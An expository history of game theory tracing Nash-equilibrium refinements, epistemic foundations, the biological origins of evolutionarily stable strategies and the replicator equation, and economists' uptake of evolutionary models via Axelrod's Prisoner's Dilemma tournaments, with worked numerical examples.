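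In 1967 and 1968 Harsanyi had already published a static way to analyze games in which players know different things about each other's preferences, options or information. Two gamblers, for example, might bet on whether a die shows a high number (4 to 6) or a low one, after one learns whether the number is even and the other whether it is prime. If the die shows 2, the first gambler knows only that it is 2, 4 or 6 and puts the chance of a high number at 2/3. The second knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5 and puts it at 1/3. The first can also work out that there is a 1/3 chance that the second has heard "prime", and both can calculate every further layer of beliefs about beliefs in the same way. Harsanyi showed that a model like this, with one chance event that gives each player private information, can represent all these differences in knowledge. Nash's definition of equilibrium then applies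 with little change.

Gul thinks that if Spence, Rothschild and Stiglitz had known Harsanyi's work, they would have dropped their dynamic questions, written down who moves when and who knows what, and looked for the equilibrium. Economists did this in the 1980s. Binmore's explanation fits the success of static equilibrium in the 1970s and 1980s, because the concept replaced attempts to describe adjustment and made the work easier. Giocoli's explanation fits the concept's earlier cold reception in the 1950s.

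Myerson also gives a reason for assuming that players are rational and understand their situation. Economists often want to know whether an institution such as an auction or a tax is badly designed. If people in a model make mistakes, a bad outcome might call for better education rather than a better institution. Assuming that they make no mistakes isolates the institution's faults. This is an argument for using Nash equilibrium to criticise institutions rather than to predict behaviour, and Myerson does not claim that it is the only possible method.

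### Threats that nobody would carry out

When economists applied Nash equilibrium to games in which players move in sequence, they found that it allowed too many outcomes. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent then decides whether to share the market or fight a price war.

| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would share |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
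| **Stay out** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

Entering and sharing is a Nash equilibrium. So is staying out when the incumbent plans to fight. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent's plan costs nothing because it never has to fight. (The entrant also stays out if the incumbent plans to fight with any probability of at least 2/3, so there are infinitely many equilibria of this kind.)

The second equilibrium depends on a threat that is not credible. If the firm did enter, the incumbent would get −1 from a price war and 2 from sharing the market, so it would share. Nash's definition does not rule out this equilibrium because it evaluates plans only at the start, when the price war has zero probability. Myerson notes that the probability is zero precisely because the threatened behaviour is so harmful.

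Selten's 1965 remedy was to require that the players' plans form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could stand as a game on its own. Here the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and only sharing is optimal in it. In simple games the theorist can find such equilibria by backward induction, solving the last decision first and working back. This began the refinement programme, the search for extra conditions that rule out unreasonable Nash equilibria. According to Gul, theories of entry deterrence had until then assumed that an incumbent could scare off rivals by keeping prices low, without explaining why the rivals should expect prices to stay low after they entered.

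But a subgame has to start at a point where the player who moves knows what has happened. Suppose the entrant now chooses between a large and a small plant, and the incumbent sees only that someone has entered. The payoffs for a large plant are as before. With a small plant, the entrant loses 1 whether the incumbent fights or shares, and the incumbent gets 3 by fighting and 2 by sharing. Because the incumbent does not know which plant it faces, its decision no longer starts a subgame, and Selten's 1965 test does not rule out the threat to fight.

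In 1975 Selten introduced the trembling hand, the idea that players may make mistakes with tiny probabilities and that an equilibrium should be the limit of equilibria in which they do. In the original entry game, if the entrant enters by mistake 1% of the time, the incumbent earns 4.94 on average by planning to fight and 4.97 by planning to share. Sharing is better however small the chance of a mistake, so the threat to fight fails. With hidden plants, fighting is the better plan if the entrant builds a small plant by mistake more than three times as often as a large one.

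In David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982), the theorist specifies what each player believes at every point where that player might move, and each player's plan must be optimal given those beliefs. According to Gul, economists preferred it to Selten's trembles because it was easier to calculate. In the hidden-plant game, sequential equilibrium allows the incumbent to fight if the incumbent believes the plant is small with a probability of at least 3/4. Since no entry occurs in this equilibrium, no experience can contradict that belief.

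Yet the belief is odd, because an entrant who builds a small plant is certain to lose 1 and could have had 0 by staying out. An incumbent who sees a rival enter should therefore conclude that the plant is large, and share. Inferring the intention behind a surprising move in this way is called forward induction.

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a stricter test than Selten's. Selten required an equilibrium to survive at least one pattern of small mistakes, while Kohlberg and Mertens required it to survive every pattern. In the entry game, for example, the threat to fight fails when the entrant's mistakes are mostly large plants. Some games have no single equilibrium that passes the stricter test, so they applied it to sets of equilibria, which made its predictions less definite.

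None of these tests can distinguish between equilibria in which any player who deviated alone would lose. In the stag hunt, a 1% chance of a mistake by the other hunter reduces the payoff to hunting stag from 4 to 3.96, which is still more than a hare is worth. The equilibrium in which both hunt hare also survives such small mistakes.

Harsanyi and Selten tried to settle such cases in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which sets out a procedure for picking one equilibrium in any finite game. In the stag hunt they gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so their theory selects the stag. Part of the procedure follows a path from initial beliefs to an equilibrium, but that path describes how players reason before they act, not how they learn from playing the game.

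The preference for the equilibrium with higher payoffs is also open to dispute. Mailath reports an argument by Robert Aumann about two workers who each get 5 if both work hard and 3 if both take it easy. If only one works hard, that worker gets nothing and the other gets 4. Each worker wants the other to work hard, regardless of their own plans. A promise to work hard therefore carries no information, and even workers who have talked it over may not trust each other enough to reach the better equilibrium.

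### How much the players must know

All these refinements assume that the players are in some Nash equilibrium. In the late 1980s theorists began to ask exactly what players would have to know for that to be true.

Rationality is common knowledge when all players are rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a two-player game, this assumption justifies only the repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Neither the stag hunt nor the original team game in Mailath's article has a dominated strategy, so every choice remains possible, including those that lead to the mismatch between Bruce and Sheila.

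Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1988 that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their beliefs about each other's choices are all common knowledge, then those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. What the players actually do need not match those beliefs.

Mailath's team game shows how this works. Two people who both work hard get 5 each, someone who works hard alone gets 0, and anyone who takes it easy gets 3. Suppose Bruce thinks there is an 80% chance that Sheila will work hard. Working hard gives him an average of 4, so he will do it. If Sheila knows both what Bruce believes and that he is rational, she can be certain that he will work hard, and she will work hard too. But if Bruce knows her belief and her rationality, he should put the chance at 100%. So they could not both have known his original belief. The same reasoning eliminates every pair of beliefs except those in the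 game's three equilibria, in which both are certain the other will work hard, both are certain the other will take it easy, or each puts the chance that the other will work hard at exactly 60%.

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger weakened the conditions in 1995. For two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs, without the endless chain of each knowing that the other knows. With three or more players, their result also assumes a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs, and their beliefs about each other's choices must still be common knowledge.

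The argument about Bruce and Sheila depends almost entirely on their knowing each other's beliefs. Mailath thinks assuming this knowledge is not much better than assuming Nash equilibrium outright. If Sheila could read Bruce's mind, there would be no coordination problem, and the theorem does not explain how she comes to know what he expects. Giocoli adds that the founders of game theory would not have recognised this foundation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern refused to treat an opponent's choice as a chance event to which a player assigns a probability, and Giocoli thinks Nash refused too.

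The 1995 result made the problem precise, but it cannot have caused the change, because many theorists had already begun to look elsewhere. Reasoning alone could justify equilibrium only by assuming that players already knew what they expected of each other. The refinements required still more reasoning, sometimes about events that would never occur under the theory. They gave conflicting answers for some games and could not select between the stag and hare equilibria. Luce and Raiffa had suggested in 1957 that experience could supply the missing expectations, but theorists would have to describe how people learn. According to Okada, researchers turned to evolutionary models and experiments in the 1990s as they grew dissatisfied with strong assumptions of rationality. Evolutionary models already existed by then. *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) traces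 how biologists adapted game theory around 1970 to creatures that do not reason about each other, and how economists adopted the biologists' version some twenty years later.

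## Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation in biology

Biologists began applying game theory in the late 1950s but made little use of it for more than a decade. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, suggested in 1958 that a butterfly species with several colour forms plays a mixed strategy against the birds that hunt it. The share of each form in the population corresponds to the probability of playing a strategy, as in the mass-action passage of Nash's thesis. Fisher had worked out a mixed strategy for the card game Le Her in 1934, without having read von Neumann. His proposal for biology took up little more than a paragraph, according to Grüne-Yanoff, and nobody followed it up.

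In 1961 the geneticist Richard Lewontin treated a whole population as a player in a game against the environment. He assumed the population would adopt the strategy with the best worst outcome. But the environment is not trying to win, and a strategy that protects the population from extinction may still lose out to other strategies within it. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, report that Lewontin soon lost faith in the idea.

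In 1967, W. D. Hamilton treated individual parents as the players. Suppose two parasitic wasps each lay 100 eggs in the same host, and the young mate only with each other. If both mothers have 50 sons, each scores 100, counting her 50 daughters and the 50 her sons mate with. If one mother switches to 25 sons, she scores about 117, because she has 75 daughters and her sons still mate with a third of all 125. If both have 25 sons, each scores 150, and neither can do better by changing alone. Hamilton called such a strategy "unexploitable". Grüne-Yanoff points out that Hamilton had in effect solved for a Nash equilibrium, but he cited no work on game theory.

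### George Price's manuscript

George Price, an American, left an engineering job at IBM to study evolutionary genetics in London. *Birth of the first ESS* (Harman 2011) describes how Price sent *Nature* a manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism" in August 1968. Maynard Smith refereed it and recommended publication if Price shortened it, but Price put it aside. Grüne-Yanoff calls the manuscript lost, but Harman has since found it, and the British Library lists it among Maynard Smith's papers.

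Maynard Smith went to the University of Chicago in 1970, partly to learn game theory. He recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he worked out the conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy there, then looked for Price's article to cite it and found that it had never appeared. He published the idea in a 1972 essay and credited Price, who he said was "better at having ideas than at publishing them". The two then wrote a paper together.

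Maynard Smith and Price made different contributions. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that the game theory and the definition were his, and that Price had argued in words that animals hold back because their opponents might retaliate. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, instead credits Price as the first to apply the logic of game theory to animal behaviour. These accounts are compatible, because an argument about retaliation can be strategic without formal game theory. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think Price took the idea from Cold War writing on deterrence, on which he had a contract to write a book.

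Nash had no visible influence on the biologists. Grüne-Yanoff finds no evidence that Hamilton, Price or Maynard Smith had read Nash's papers. Maynard Smith owned Luce and Raiffa's textbook, but he said he mainly took the payoff matrix from game theory. When someone asked why he never cited Nash, he replied, "Who is Nash?" Selten later said that Nash equilibrium was the basis of game theory's success in biology. This is historically wrong, but the biologists' condition for evolutionary stability does include the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

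### Why animals hold back in fights

Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why males hold back, when one that fought to kill would seem likely to win more mates. The usual answer was that restraint preserves the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought that selection between groups could rarely be strong enough to produce it, so restraint had to benefit the individual.

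To test whether it could, they simulated contests on a computer. Two animals take turns, and at each turn an animal uses conventional tactics, such as wrestling, uses dangerous ones, such as biting, or retreats. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreats. They compared five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as its opponent does.
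- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, until it is injured or its opponent retreats.
- Bully uses dangerous tactics against a conventional opponent, turns conventional if the opponent hits back, and retreats from a second dangerous move.
- Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with another.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if its opponent does not hit back.

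Winning was worth 60, a serious injury −100 and each scratch −2. An uninjured animal also earned up to 20 for the time and energy it saved in a short contest. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Hawk | Bully | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
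| **Bully** | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

In a population of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, so only the Hawk column matters. Hawks lose 19.5 on average in these contests, while a Mouse gains 19.5 by running away, so Hawk cannot last as the common strategy. In the Retaliator column, no strategy earns more than Retaliator's own 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that selection on individuals favours restraint, provided that animals hit back when attacked.

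The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If a dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time, striking first would be the better strategy, and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also be stable if retreating unhurt were as bad as being injured, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life. Leimar and McNamara think that how dangerously animals fight depends mainly on what they could still gain later in life, and that this explanation has held up better than the one based on retaliation.

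### The two conditions for evolutionary stability

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that earns more than any rare alternative once nearly everyone uses it. Let E(I, J) be the average payoff to strategy I against strategy J. I is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy J:

```
1.  E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I)
2.  if E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J)
```

While J is rare, almost every opponent uses I, so the first condition compares how the two strategies do against I. This is Nash's condition for an equilibrium in which both players use I. If the two strategies do equally well against I, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with J, and the second condition requires I to do better than J in those meetings.

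Retaliator fails the second condition. Mouse does as well against Retaliator as Retaliator does against itself, and both earn 29.0 against Mouse. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS even though they noticed the tie and calculated that once mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type because it exploits them.

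The geneticists J. Gale and L. Eaves showed in 1975 that a new ESS appears if only some of the five strategies are considered. Under the payoffs in the table, for example, Hawks and Bullies both earn 20.4 in a population of about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies. A Mouse would earn 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so no restrained strategy can invade. A population that started out violent could therefore stay violent under the payoffs that Maynard Smith and Price chose.

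The Hawk-Dove game is much easier to check. Richter and Lehtonen (2023), in *Half a century of evolutionary games*, describe it as a later simplification of these simulations, though Maynard Smith remembered inventing it in Chicago during the Vietnam War. With the payoffs used earlier, a Hawk earns −1 against a Hawk while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk, so Hawk is not an ESS. Dove is not one either, because a Hawk earns 2 against a Dove while a Dove earns only 1.

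That leaves the mixed strategy of playing Hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, so the first condition holds as a tie and the result depends on the second. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability *q*, the mixed strategy earns 1.5 − 2*q*, and the mutant earns 1 − 2*q*² against itself. The difference is 2(*q* − ½)², which is positive unless *q* is one half, so the mixed strategy is the only ESS in this game.

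Maynard Smith and Price also considered contests in which the animals cannot hurt each other and the one willing to continue longer wins. Suppose the prize is worth *v* and both animals lose one unit of payoff for each unit of time until one gives up. No fixed limit is an ESS, because a mutant with a slightly higher limit would always win, and if the limit is above *v*, a mutant that gave up at once would do better. The ESS is to draw the limit at random from an exponential distribution with mean *v*. Against this strategy every limit has an average payoff of zero, so the animals' combined losses equal, on average, the value of the prize.

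The definition of an ESS refers to invasion, but it is a static test. It checks whether one kind of mutant at a time could spread in a population where everyone already uses the strategy. It contains no rule for how the population changes and does not explain how everyone came to use the strategy. In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare are both ESSs. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because any mutant earns zero against both the equal mixture and itself. Maynard Smith acknowledged that biologists would have to study change as well as constancy when a game has several ESSs or none, though he considered cases with none unimportant.

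The idea spread quickly anyway. Richard Dawkins gave it a chapter in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and guessed that it might turn out to be one of the most important advances in evolutionary theory since Darwin. In *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability*, Sigmund credits the book with making the ESS famous at once.

### Taylor and Jonker's equation

Peter Taylor heard Maynard Smith lecture in 1975 and was struck that biologists modeled each situation separately, with no common mathematics. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave a rule for how the mix of strategies in a population changes. They assumed that each animal uses one pure strategy for life, that its offspring use the same one, and that a strategy's payoff is the rate at which its users multiply.

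Let *n*ᵢ be the number of animals using strategy *i*, *N* the total number, *x*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N* the strategy's share and *F*ᵢ its payoff. Let *F* without a subscript be the population's average payoff. Then

```
nᵢ′ = nᵢ Fᵢ        (each strategy multiplies at its own rate)
N′  = N F          (the total grows at the average rate)
xᵢ′ = nᵢ′/N − (nᵢ/N)(N′/N) = xᵢ (Fᵢ − F)
```

The last line is the replicator equation, which Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named in 1983. The middle step uses the quotient rule. The total population drops out, so the equation holds whether the population is growing or shrinking. A strategy can lose share even while the number of its users grows.

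With two strategies the equation reduces to a single line. If *p* is the share of Hawks, a Hawk's payoff exceeds the population average by (1 − *p*) times the difference between a Hawk's payoff and a Dove's. Hawks earn 2 − 3*p* and Doves 1 − *p*, so the difference is 1 − 2*p*, and

```
dp/dt = p (1 − p)(1 − 2p)
```

The rate is zero at 0, ½ and 1, the three rest points in the earlier diagram. For a population that starts at 10% Hawks, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, so the Hawks' share initially rises at 7.2 percentage points per unit of time. The rise is fastest, at 9.6 points per unit, when Hawks make up 21% of the population. Their share reaches 45% after five units and 49.6% after ten. After that, the gap to 50% shrinks by about 39% per unit. The Doves keep multiplying throughout, but more slowly than the Hawks.

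### What the equation proves about equilibrium

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) collects the basic results linking the replicator equation to Nash equilibrium. These results have short proofs and are together known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator equation. At an equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff, since otherwise some animals would gain by switching. Each of these strategies therefore earns the average payoff, and its share of the population does not change. The unused strategies stay at a share of zero, because zero times any growth rate is zero.

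Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more than the average there and, by continuity, in all nearby states. If a few animals adopt that strategy, its share grows exponentially while the population stays nearby, so the population must move away. This happens when a Hawk appears among Doves.

Similar reasoning explains Weibull's result that if a population starts with all strategies present and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. If the limit were anything else, some strategy's share would eventually grow at a rate that stays above a fixed positive number. The share would then grow without bound, which is impossible.

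An ESS is asymptotically stable. The proof needs a quantity that keeps rising until the population reaches the ESS. Let *e*ᵢ be the share of strategy *i* at the ESS, and define

```
V = x₁^e₁ × x₂^e₂ × … × xₙ^eₙ
```

V is largest when every share equals its ESS value. Under the replicator equation, V grows at a proportional rate equal to the ESS strategy's payoff in the current population minus the population's average payoff. Near the ESS this difference is positive, because a nearby population is the ESS mixed with a small amount of another strategy, and the two ESS conditions ensure that the ESS earns more than that strategy. V therefore rises until the shares reach the ESS. In Hawk-Dove, V is the square root of the product of the Hawks' and Doves' shares. Starting from 10% Hawks, it rises from 0.3 towards its maximum of 0.5 at the proportional rate 2(*p* − ½)², the same expression that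 appeared in the second ESS condition.

Taylor and Jonker proved this result for nearly all ESSs by approximating the equation near the rest point. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund gave the proof with V in 1979, and it covers every ESS. They also showed that an ESS that uses all the strategies attracts every population in which all of them are present. (In rock-paper-scissors the rate of growth of V is zero, which is why the population circles.)

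The result that an ESS is dynamically stable depends on continuous change. Taylor and Jonker considered a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose a little when they tie. Equal shares of the three strategies are then an ESS, and under the replicator equation the population spirals in toward them. If generations do not overlap, the population changes in jumps, overshoots and need not return to equal shares. Evolutionary stability therefore does not guarantee stability under every reasonable rule of inheritance.

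### A stable state that is not an ESS

The converse is also false. Taylor and Jonker gave this game with three strategies:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Strategy 2** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When the shares of the three strategies are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, each strategy earns 86/35, or about 2.46, so the population is at rest. Suppose a small group enters in which 18/35 use strategy 1, 17/35 use strategy 2 and nobody uses strategy 3. Against the residents, the group also averages 86/35. Against the group, its own members average 2.264 and the residents average 2.242, so the second condition fails and the resting state is not an ESS.

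The group nevertheless fails to take over under the replicator equation, because its members earn different payoffs. Against the group, strategy 2 earns 3.06 and strategy 1 earns 1.51. Strategy 2 therefore multiplies faster, and the group loses the proportions that gave it an advantage. The population circles the resting state about once every six units of time. Each circuit brings it roughly four fifths closer to that state, which is therefore asymptotically stable.

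The group could invade if its members shared their offspring to keep their proportions constant. It could also invade if each member inherited a mixed strategy that played 1 and 2 in the group's proportions, since all members would then do equally well. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem by Ross Cressman that the ESSs are exactly the states that remain stable whatever mixed strategies the animals may inherit. The ESS is therefore the stricter test, and which test is appropriate depends on what parents pass on.

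Taylor and Jonker concluded that strict dynamic stability was the correct criterion if different types cannot share offspring. They nevertheless expected biologists to go on using the ESS, for four reasons. It was easy to use, even with infinitely many strategies. It did not require an assumption about how payoff turns into growth, and a different assumption might change which states are stable. The games biologists had studied seemed to have enough ESSs to account for what they observed. And many of those games had only two strategies, where the two criteria coincide. Their equation eventually became the standard dynamic of the field, and Grüne-Yanoff finds their modesty about it extraordinary.

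### The objection from genetics

Neither the ESS nor the replicator equation includes sexual reproduction. Offspring with two parents do not simply copy the strategy of one, so population geneticists doubted that results for copying would carry over. The statistician Patrick Moran and the mathematician Samuel Karlin were among those who showed in the 1960s and 1970s that natural selection can lower a population's average fitness when several genes affect survival together. Biologists had often read a theorem of Fisher's as proof that selection always raises average fitness.

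Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, names two causes. The first is that payoffs depend on what others do. In the Hawk-Dove population that starts at 10% Hawks, the average payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.5 as Hawks spread. This does not undermine the ESS, which does not assume that evolution maximises anything. The second cause, recombination, is more serious because sexual reproduction breaks up gene combinations every generation, so even the combination with the highest payoff may fail to spread.

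The available genes may also be unable to produce the ESS. Suppose that a gene has two versions, *A* and *a*, and that animals with *AA* play Hawk 10% of the time, those with *Aa* 20% and those with *aa* 40%. Hawk does better than Dove as long as it makes up less than half of all play, so *a* spreads until every animal has two copies. Evolution then stops with Hawk played 40% of the time, short of the ESS of 50%.

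Lewontin pressed this kind of objection. In 1975 and 1976 the mathematician Ilan Eshel worked in Lewontin's laboratory on the genetics of the sex ratio, and Lewontin reported to his sponsor that the ESS "rarely" matched a stable state of the genetic model. Maynard Smith took the problem seriously but would not wait for a solution. He wrote to a colleague in 1985, "We are never going to know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour."

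Eshel himself, working with Marcus Feldman and others, answered this by separating short-term from long-term evolution. In the short term the shares of existing genes change until they settle, and in the long term new mutations may upset that balance. In the example above, 40% is only a temporary stop. Carriers of a new version of the gene that made them play Hawk slightly more often would earn more than the residents, so the version would spread and move the population closer to 50%. Only a state that no new mutation can invade is a final stop. Eshel, Feldman and Sabin Lessard showed for models with two recombining genes that such states are the ones in which the population's average behaviour is an ESS. Peter Hammerstein compared the process to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its last one, and he and Selten defended the ESS on similar grounds.

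This argument answers the claim that genetics makes the ESS irrelevant, but only if mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between them and the right ones eventually occur. As Eshel admitted, it does not show that any particular population has reached its ESS. Grodwohl and Parker suspect that it mostly reassured biologists who were already comfortable with the method. It also uses a dynamic to justify a static test, because whether the population's final state is an ESS depends on how mutations arrive and spread.

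### Signals that are stable but hard to evolve

A population can fail to reach an ESS even without genetic complications. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman argue that biologists often confuse why a behaviour persists with how it evolved, and that an ESS explains only why it persists. Their examples are games about communication.

The philosopher David Lewis described a game in which a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it. Its only ESSs are systems of perfect communication. Since the players' interests are identical, some biologists concluded that honest signals should evolve.

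Under the replicator equation, almost every starting population ends up with perfect communication when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. If one state is nine times as likely as the other, many starting populations do not. A receiver who ignores the signal and always chooses the act for the common state is right 90% of the time. Responding to a signal with the act for the rare state does better only if senders use that signal more than nine times as often in the rare state as in the common one. In a population where they don't, receivers who heed signals die out, and senders then gain nothing by being informative. The resulting population is not at an ESS, because a mutant sender does as well as the others. But the mutant does no better, so selection does not move the population away. With three equally likely states, about 5% of starting populations end up with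 only partial communication.

Lewis's game has more than one ESS, so Maynard Smith's own warning applies to it. The Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith invented in 1991, is a harder case. A child is either needy or healthy and may beg for food, but begging reduces its fitness. The parent, who cannot see the child's condition, decides whether to give up the food. A healthy child also wants food that the parent would rather keep, so harmless begging would be worthless as a signal. If begging reduces fitness enough, only a needy child benefits from it, and honest begging is the game's only ESS. Biologists took this to explain why honest signals survive conflicts of interest.

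Huttegger and Zollman accept that honest begging is stable, but in their simulations it evolved less often than states in which begging carries no information, and in some cases fewer than 20% of starting populations reached it. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann had pointed out in 1997 that both parent and child can be better off without the costly signal. When begging costs less than honesty requires, a third state is possible, in which needy children always beg, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents sometimes respond. This state is an equilibrium but not an ESS, so a biologist who looked only for ESSs would miss it.

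The percentages are weaker evidence than the existence of the other outcomes. They are calculated as if every starting population were equally likely, although the ancestors of a signalling species probably did not begin with a random mixture of strategies. They also leave out mutation. Theorists who added it to Lewis's game found that perfect communication could evolve from every starting point at some mutation rates but not at others. Huttegger and Zollman recommend using the ESS to find states that could last and a dynamic to judge whether a population is likely to reach them.

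## How economists used evolutionary models to choose between equilibria

Evolutionary game theory reached economists through a political scientist. In 1980 Robert Axelrod published the results of two computer tournaments in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to Grüne-Yanoff, he was apparently the first to apply the ESS to a game between humans in a social-science journal. The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

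| | against Cooperate | against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would earn more by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes this if nobody knows which round will be the last. A player can then punish a defection in later rounds, so cooperating in every round can be an equilibrium. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many others. Game theorists had proved this in the early 1950s and called it the folk theorem, a name that mathematicians working on biological models later reused for their results on the replicator equation. If everyone knows which round is last, both players defect in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so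 on back to the first round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the repeated game well, so he invited people who had written about it to submit computer programs. He received 14 entries from economists, psychologists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200.

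The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won with an average of 504 points. Submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often. Joss played the same way, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. When the two met, Joss's unprovoked defection in round 6 led them to take turns retaliating. After a second in round 25, both defected for the rest of the match, and Joss won by 241 to 236.

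Tit for Tat won the tournament because it did well with cooperative programs and lost little to the others. Eight entries never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds, and they took the top eight places. They averaged 472 to 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. A program more forgiving than Tit for Tat, which defected only after two defections in a row, would have beaten them all. Axelrod had sent it to contestants as a sample, but nobody submitted it.

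The second tournament had 63 programs, written by people who knew the results of the first, and Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod then ran a simulation in which programs that scored well became more numerous in the next generation, much as in the replicator equation. Tit for Tat became the most common program.

A population with only two programs, Tit for Tat and one that always defects, shows why cooperation can spread in this way. Over 200 rounds, two Tit for Tats score 600 each and two defectors score 200 each. When the two types meet, the defector scores 204 and Tit for Tat 199. Tit for Tat therefore scores 1 point less than a defector would against defectors, but 396 more against Tit for Tat, so it has the higher average once it makes up more than 1/397 of the population, or about 0.25%.

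Tit for Tat is not an ESS, although Axelrod suggested it could be. Retaliator is not one for the same reason. A program that always cooperates scores 600 against both Tit for Tat and itself, so it can become more common by chance.

### What Binmore rejected and what he granted

Economists mostly criticised or ignored Axelrod, partly because he relied on simulation. Binmore, among the harshest critics, pointed out in a 1998 review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation* that the folk theorem had shown long before that cooperation could be an equilibrium of the repeated game. He also thought that Tit for Tat had not done especially well. When the economist Bruce Linster repeated the simulation, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor but made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population, alongside several other programs. It had come out on top in five of the six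 starting mixtures Axelrod tried, but when Linster tried all possible mixtures, it did so in only about a quarter.

The choice of programs mattered as well. Linster also started with all 26 programs that need no more than two internal states. From a wide variety of starting mixtures, Grim, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects forever, made up more than half of the final population. In much longer simulations with random mutation, Probst found that Tit for Tat succeeded only at first and that exploitative programs won in the long run. The simplest of these, Tat for Tit, defects until its opponent defects too, and then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two copies defect once and then cooperate, so each scores 598 over 200 rounds. Against a program that always cooperates, Tat for Tit defects every round and scores 1,000.

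In 1992 the economist John Nachbar made the more basic objection that Axelrod had inadvertently simulated a game with a fixed last round, in which no equilibrium includes cooperation. In a 200-round game, a program that plays Tit for Tat but defects in the last round scores 602 against Tit for Tat, which scores 600 against itself. It would therefore spread until a program that defects in the last two rounds replaced it, and so on. Binmore agreed with Nachbar but did not think the mistake invalidated the results, because none of the 63 programs exploited the last round and Linster's results for a game without a fixed last round were close to Axelrod's.

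Even so, Binmore credited Axelrod with drawing game theorists' attention to evolution as a way to choose among the many equilibria of the folk theorem. By 1998, he wrote, this was "the standard approach to the equilibrium selection problem in game theory."

Grüne-Yanoff finds that the economists who adopted evolutionary models in the 1980s and 1990s all hoped to fix a problem in ordinary game theory. Some wanted to keep Nash equilibrium without assuming that players reason perfectly. Others wanted to choose between equilibria or to explain how social norms arise.

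### Keeping Nash equilibrium

In the late 1980s, theorists were learning how much players would have to know about each other to reach an equilibrium by reasoning. Evolutionary models seemed to make this knowledge unnecessary. Binmore argued that insects hardly think at all, so rationality could not be crucial to game theory if game theory predicted their behaviour.

Biologists and their mathematical collaborators had already found most of the links between evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium, but in 1986 Immanuel Bomze proved them in the *International Journal of Game Theory* and related them to the equilibrium concepts that game theorists used. Eric van Damme, who had written his doctoral thesis on refinements of Nash equilibrium, included Bomze's results in a 1987 book, and later books by Weibull and Samuelson also built on them.

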